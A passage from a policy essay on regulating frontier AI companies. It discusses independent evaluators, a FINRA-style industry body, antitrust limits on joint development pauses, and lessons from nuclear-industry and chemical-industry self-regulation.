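The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also use independent verifiers. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that devised the idea and helped draft the bill. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". Wiblin notes that Anthropic's draft federal bill would stop states from requiring independent evaluation.

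Europe comes closer to requiring outside review. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for a qualified evaluator but fail to appoint one. The second exception could become important, since the evaluator METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

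A law that requires audits can still achieve little. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers could decide for themselves whether their tool was covered, so nobody could tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or exempt. To avoid this problem, an audit law for AI would have to name the companies it covers.

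It would also have to keep auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and about $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts. Congress then banned auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the companies they audit, required independent directors to choose the auditor, and created a board to inspect audit firms. Under a similar rule, Goodfire, which will help OpenAI's researchers debug their models, could not also certify that those models were safe.

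### A self-regulatory body with legal power

Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, wants AI companies to write binding rules together under government supervision. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that every American brokerage firm must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects members and can fine or ban them. The SEC supervises it and can change its rules.

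Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar agency for AI and require the largest developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already includes most of them. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. A developer that released the model without them could face a fine, a suspension of the model or, at worst, a ban on operating. Minor rule changes could take effect at once, and the agency could reverse them later.

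Unlike voluntary review, an industry body with mandatory membership would prevent companies from leaving when a rival pulled ahead, and its members' fees would fund evaluators so that none depended on one client. The body could also hire people at market salaries, which government agencies usually can't.

The obvious weakness of an industry body is that competing companies control it. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins high. The dealers' self-regulatory body had not stopped them, and the SEC later required it to put more outsiders on its board. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each rich enough to lobby the supervising agency. Thomas suggests strong independent directors and an agency that can sue when the industry body doesn't act, but those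 safeguards would help only if the government wanted to use them.

### Why companies hesitate to pause together

Companies could cooperate without waiting for Congress, but the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

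Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks a joint pause would be among the hardest cases under antitrust law. If several companies agree to stop building a kind of model until they can make it safe, a court could treat this as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence. Sharing incident reports or safety methods is much less risky. Even so, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, possibly because of antitrust worries.

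A federal law gives joint research more lenient antitrust treatment, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of an agreement before they sign it.

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint pause, but companies could also use it as an excuse. The law doesn't stop a company from pausing alone, letting in outside evaluators or asking the Justice Department for an opinion.

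### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained INPO's power over its members. Each utility believed that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

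INPO sent teams that included engineers from other utilities to inspect and grade every plant. It kept the grades from the public but showed them to the utilities' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where those with bad grades sat among their peers. Insurers also considered the grades. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s, though government regulation also tightened in that period.

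Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the utility's directors a damning letter, and the utility's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it.

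The chemical industry tried self-regulation without that kind of pressure. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that members had to adopt. In its early years, the program had no outside inspections, and the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes.

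Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme with data on about 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggested that companies could join to improve their reputations while doing little to reduce their emissions.

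Later research on accidents was more favourable. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut members' accidents by about two-thirds. Companies may have followed the codes where doing so served their own interests, since an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. An AI company likewise has stronger reasons to prevent a breach that would embarrass it than to prevent harm that falls mostly on others.

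| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Somewhat | Somewhat, but a rival may also gain customers |
| Members inspect one another | Yes | No | No, apart from limited joint tests |
| Poor performers pay a price | Yes, with peers, insurers and directors | Hardly any | Bad publicity, but no penalty from an industry body |
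| A regulator can shut them down | Yes | Sometimes, under separate laws | The EU can withdraw a model from its market, while American powers are improvised |
| Members can share methods freely | Mostly | Less so | No, because they compete on them |

AI companies are more like the chemical makers than the nuclear operators. Congress could provide penalties and a regulator, but the last condition is harder to meet because AI companies compete with each other. Most American utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so an engineer from one could inspect another's reactor without learning anything that would win away its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's next model would learn things that could help OpenAI do that. An AI version of INPO would need its own permanent inspectors, who would be barred from joining a rival company until the secrets they had seen were out of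 date.
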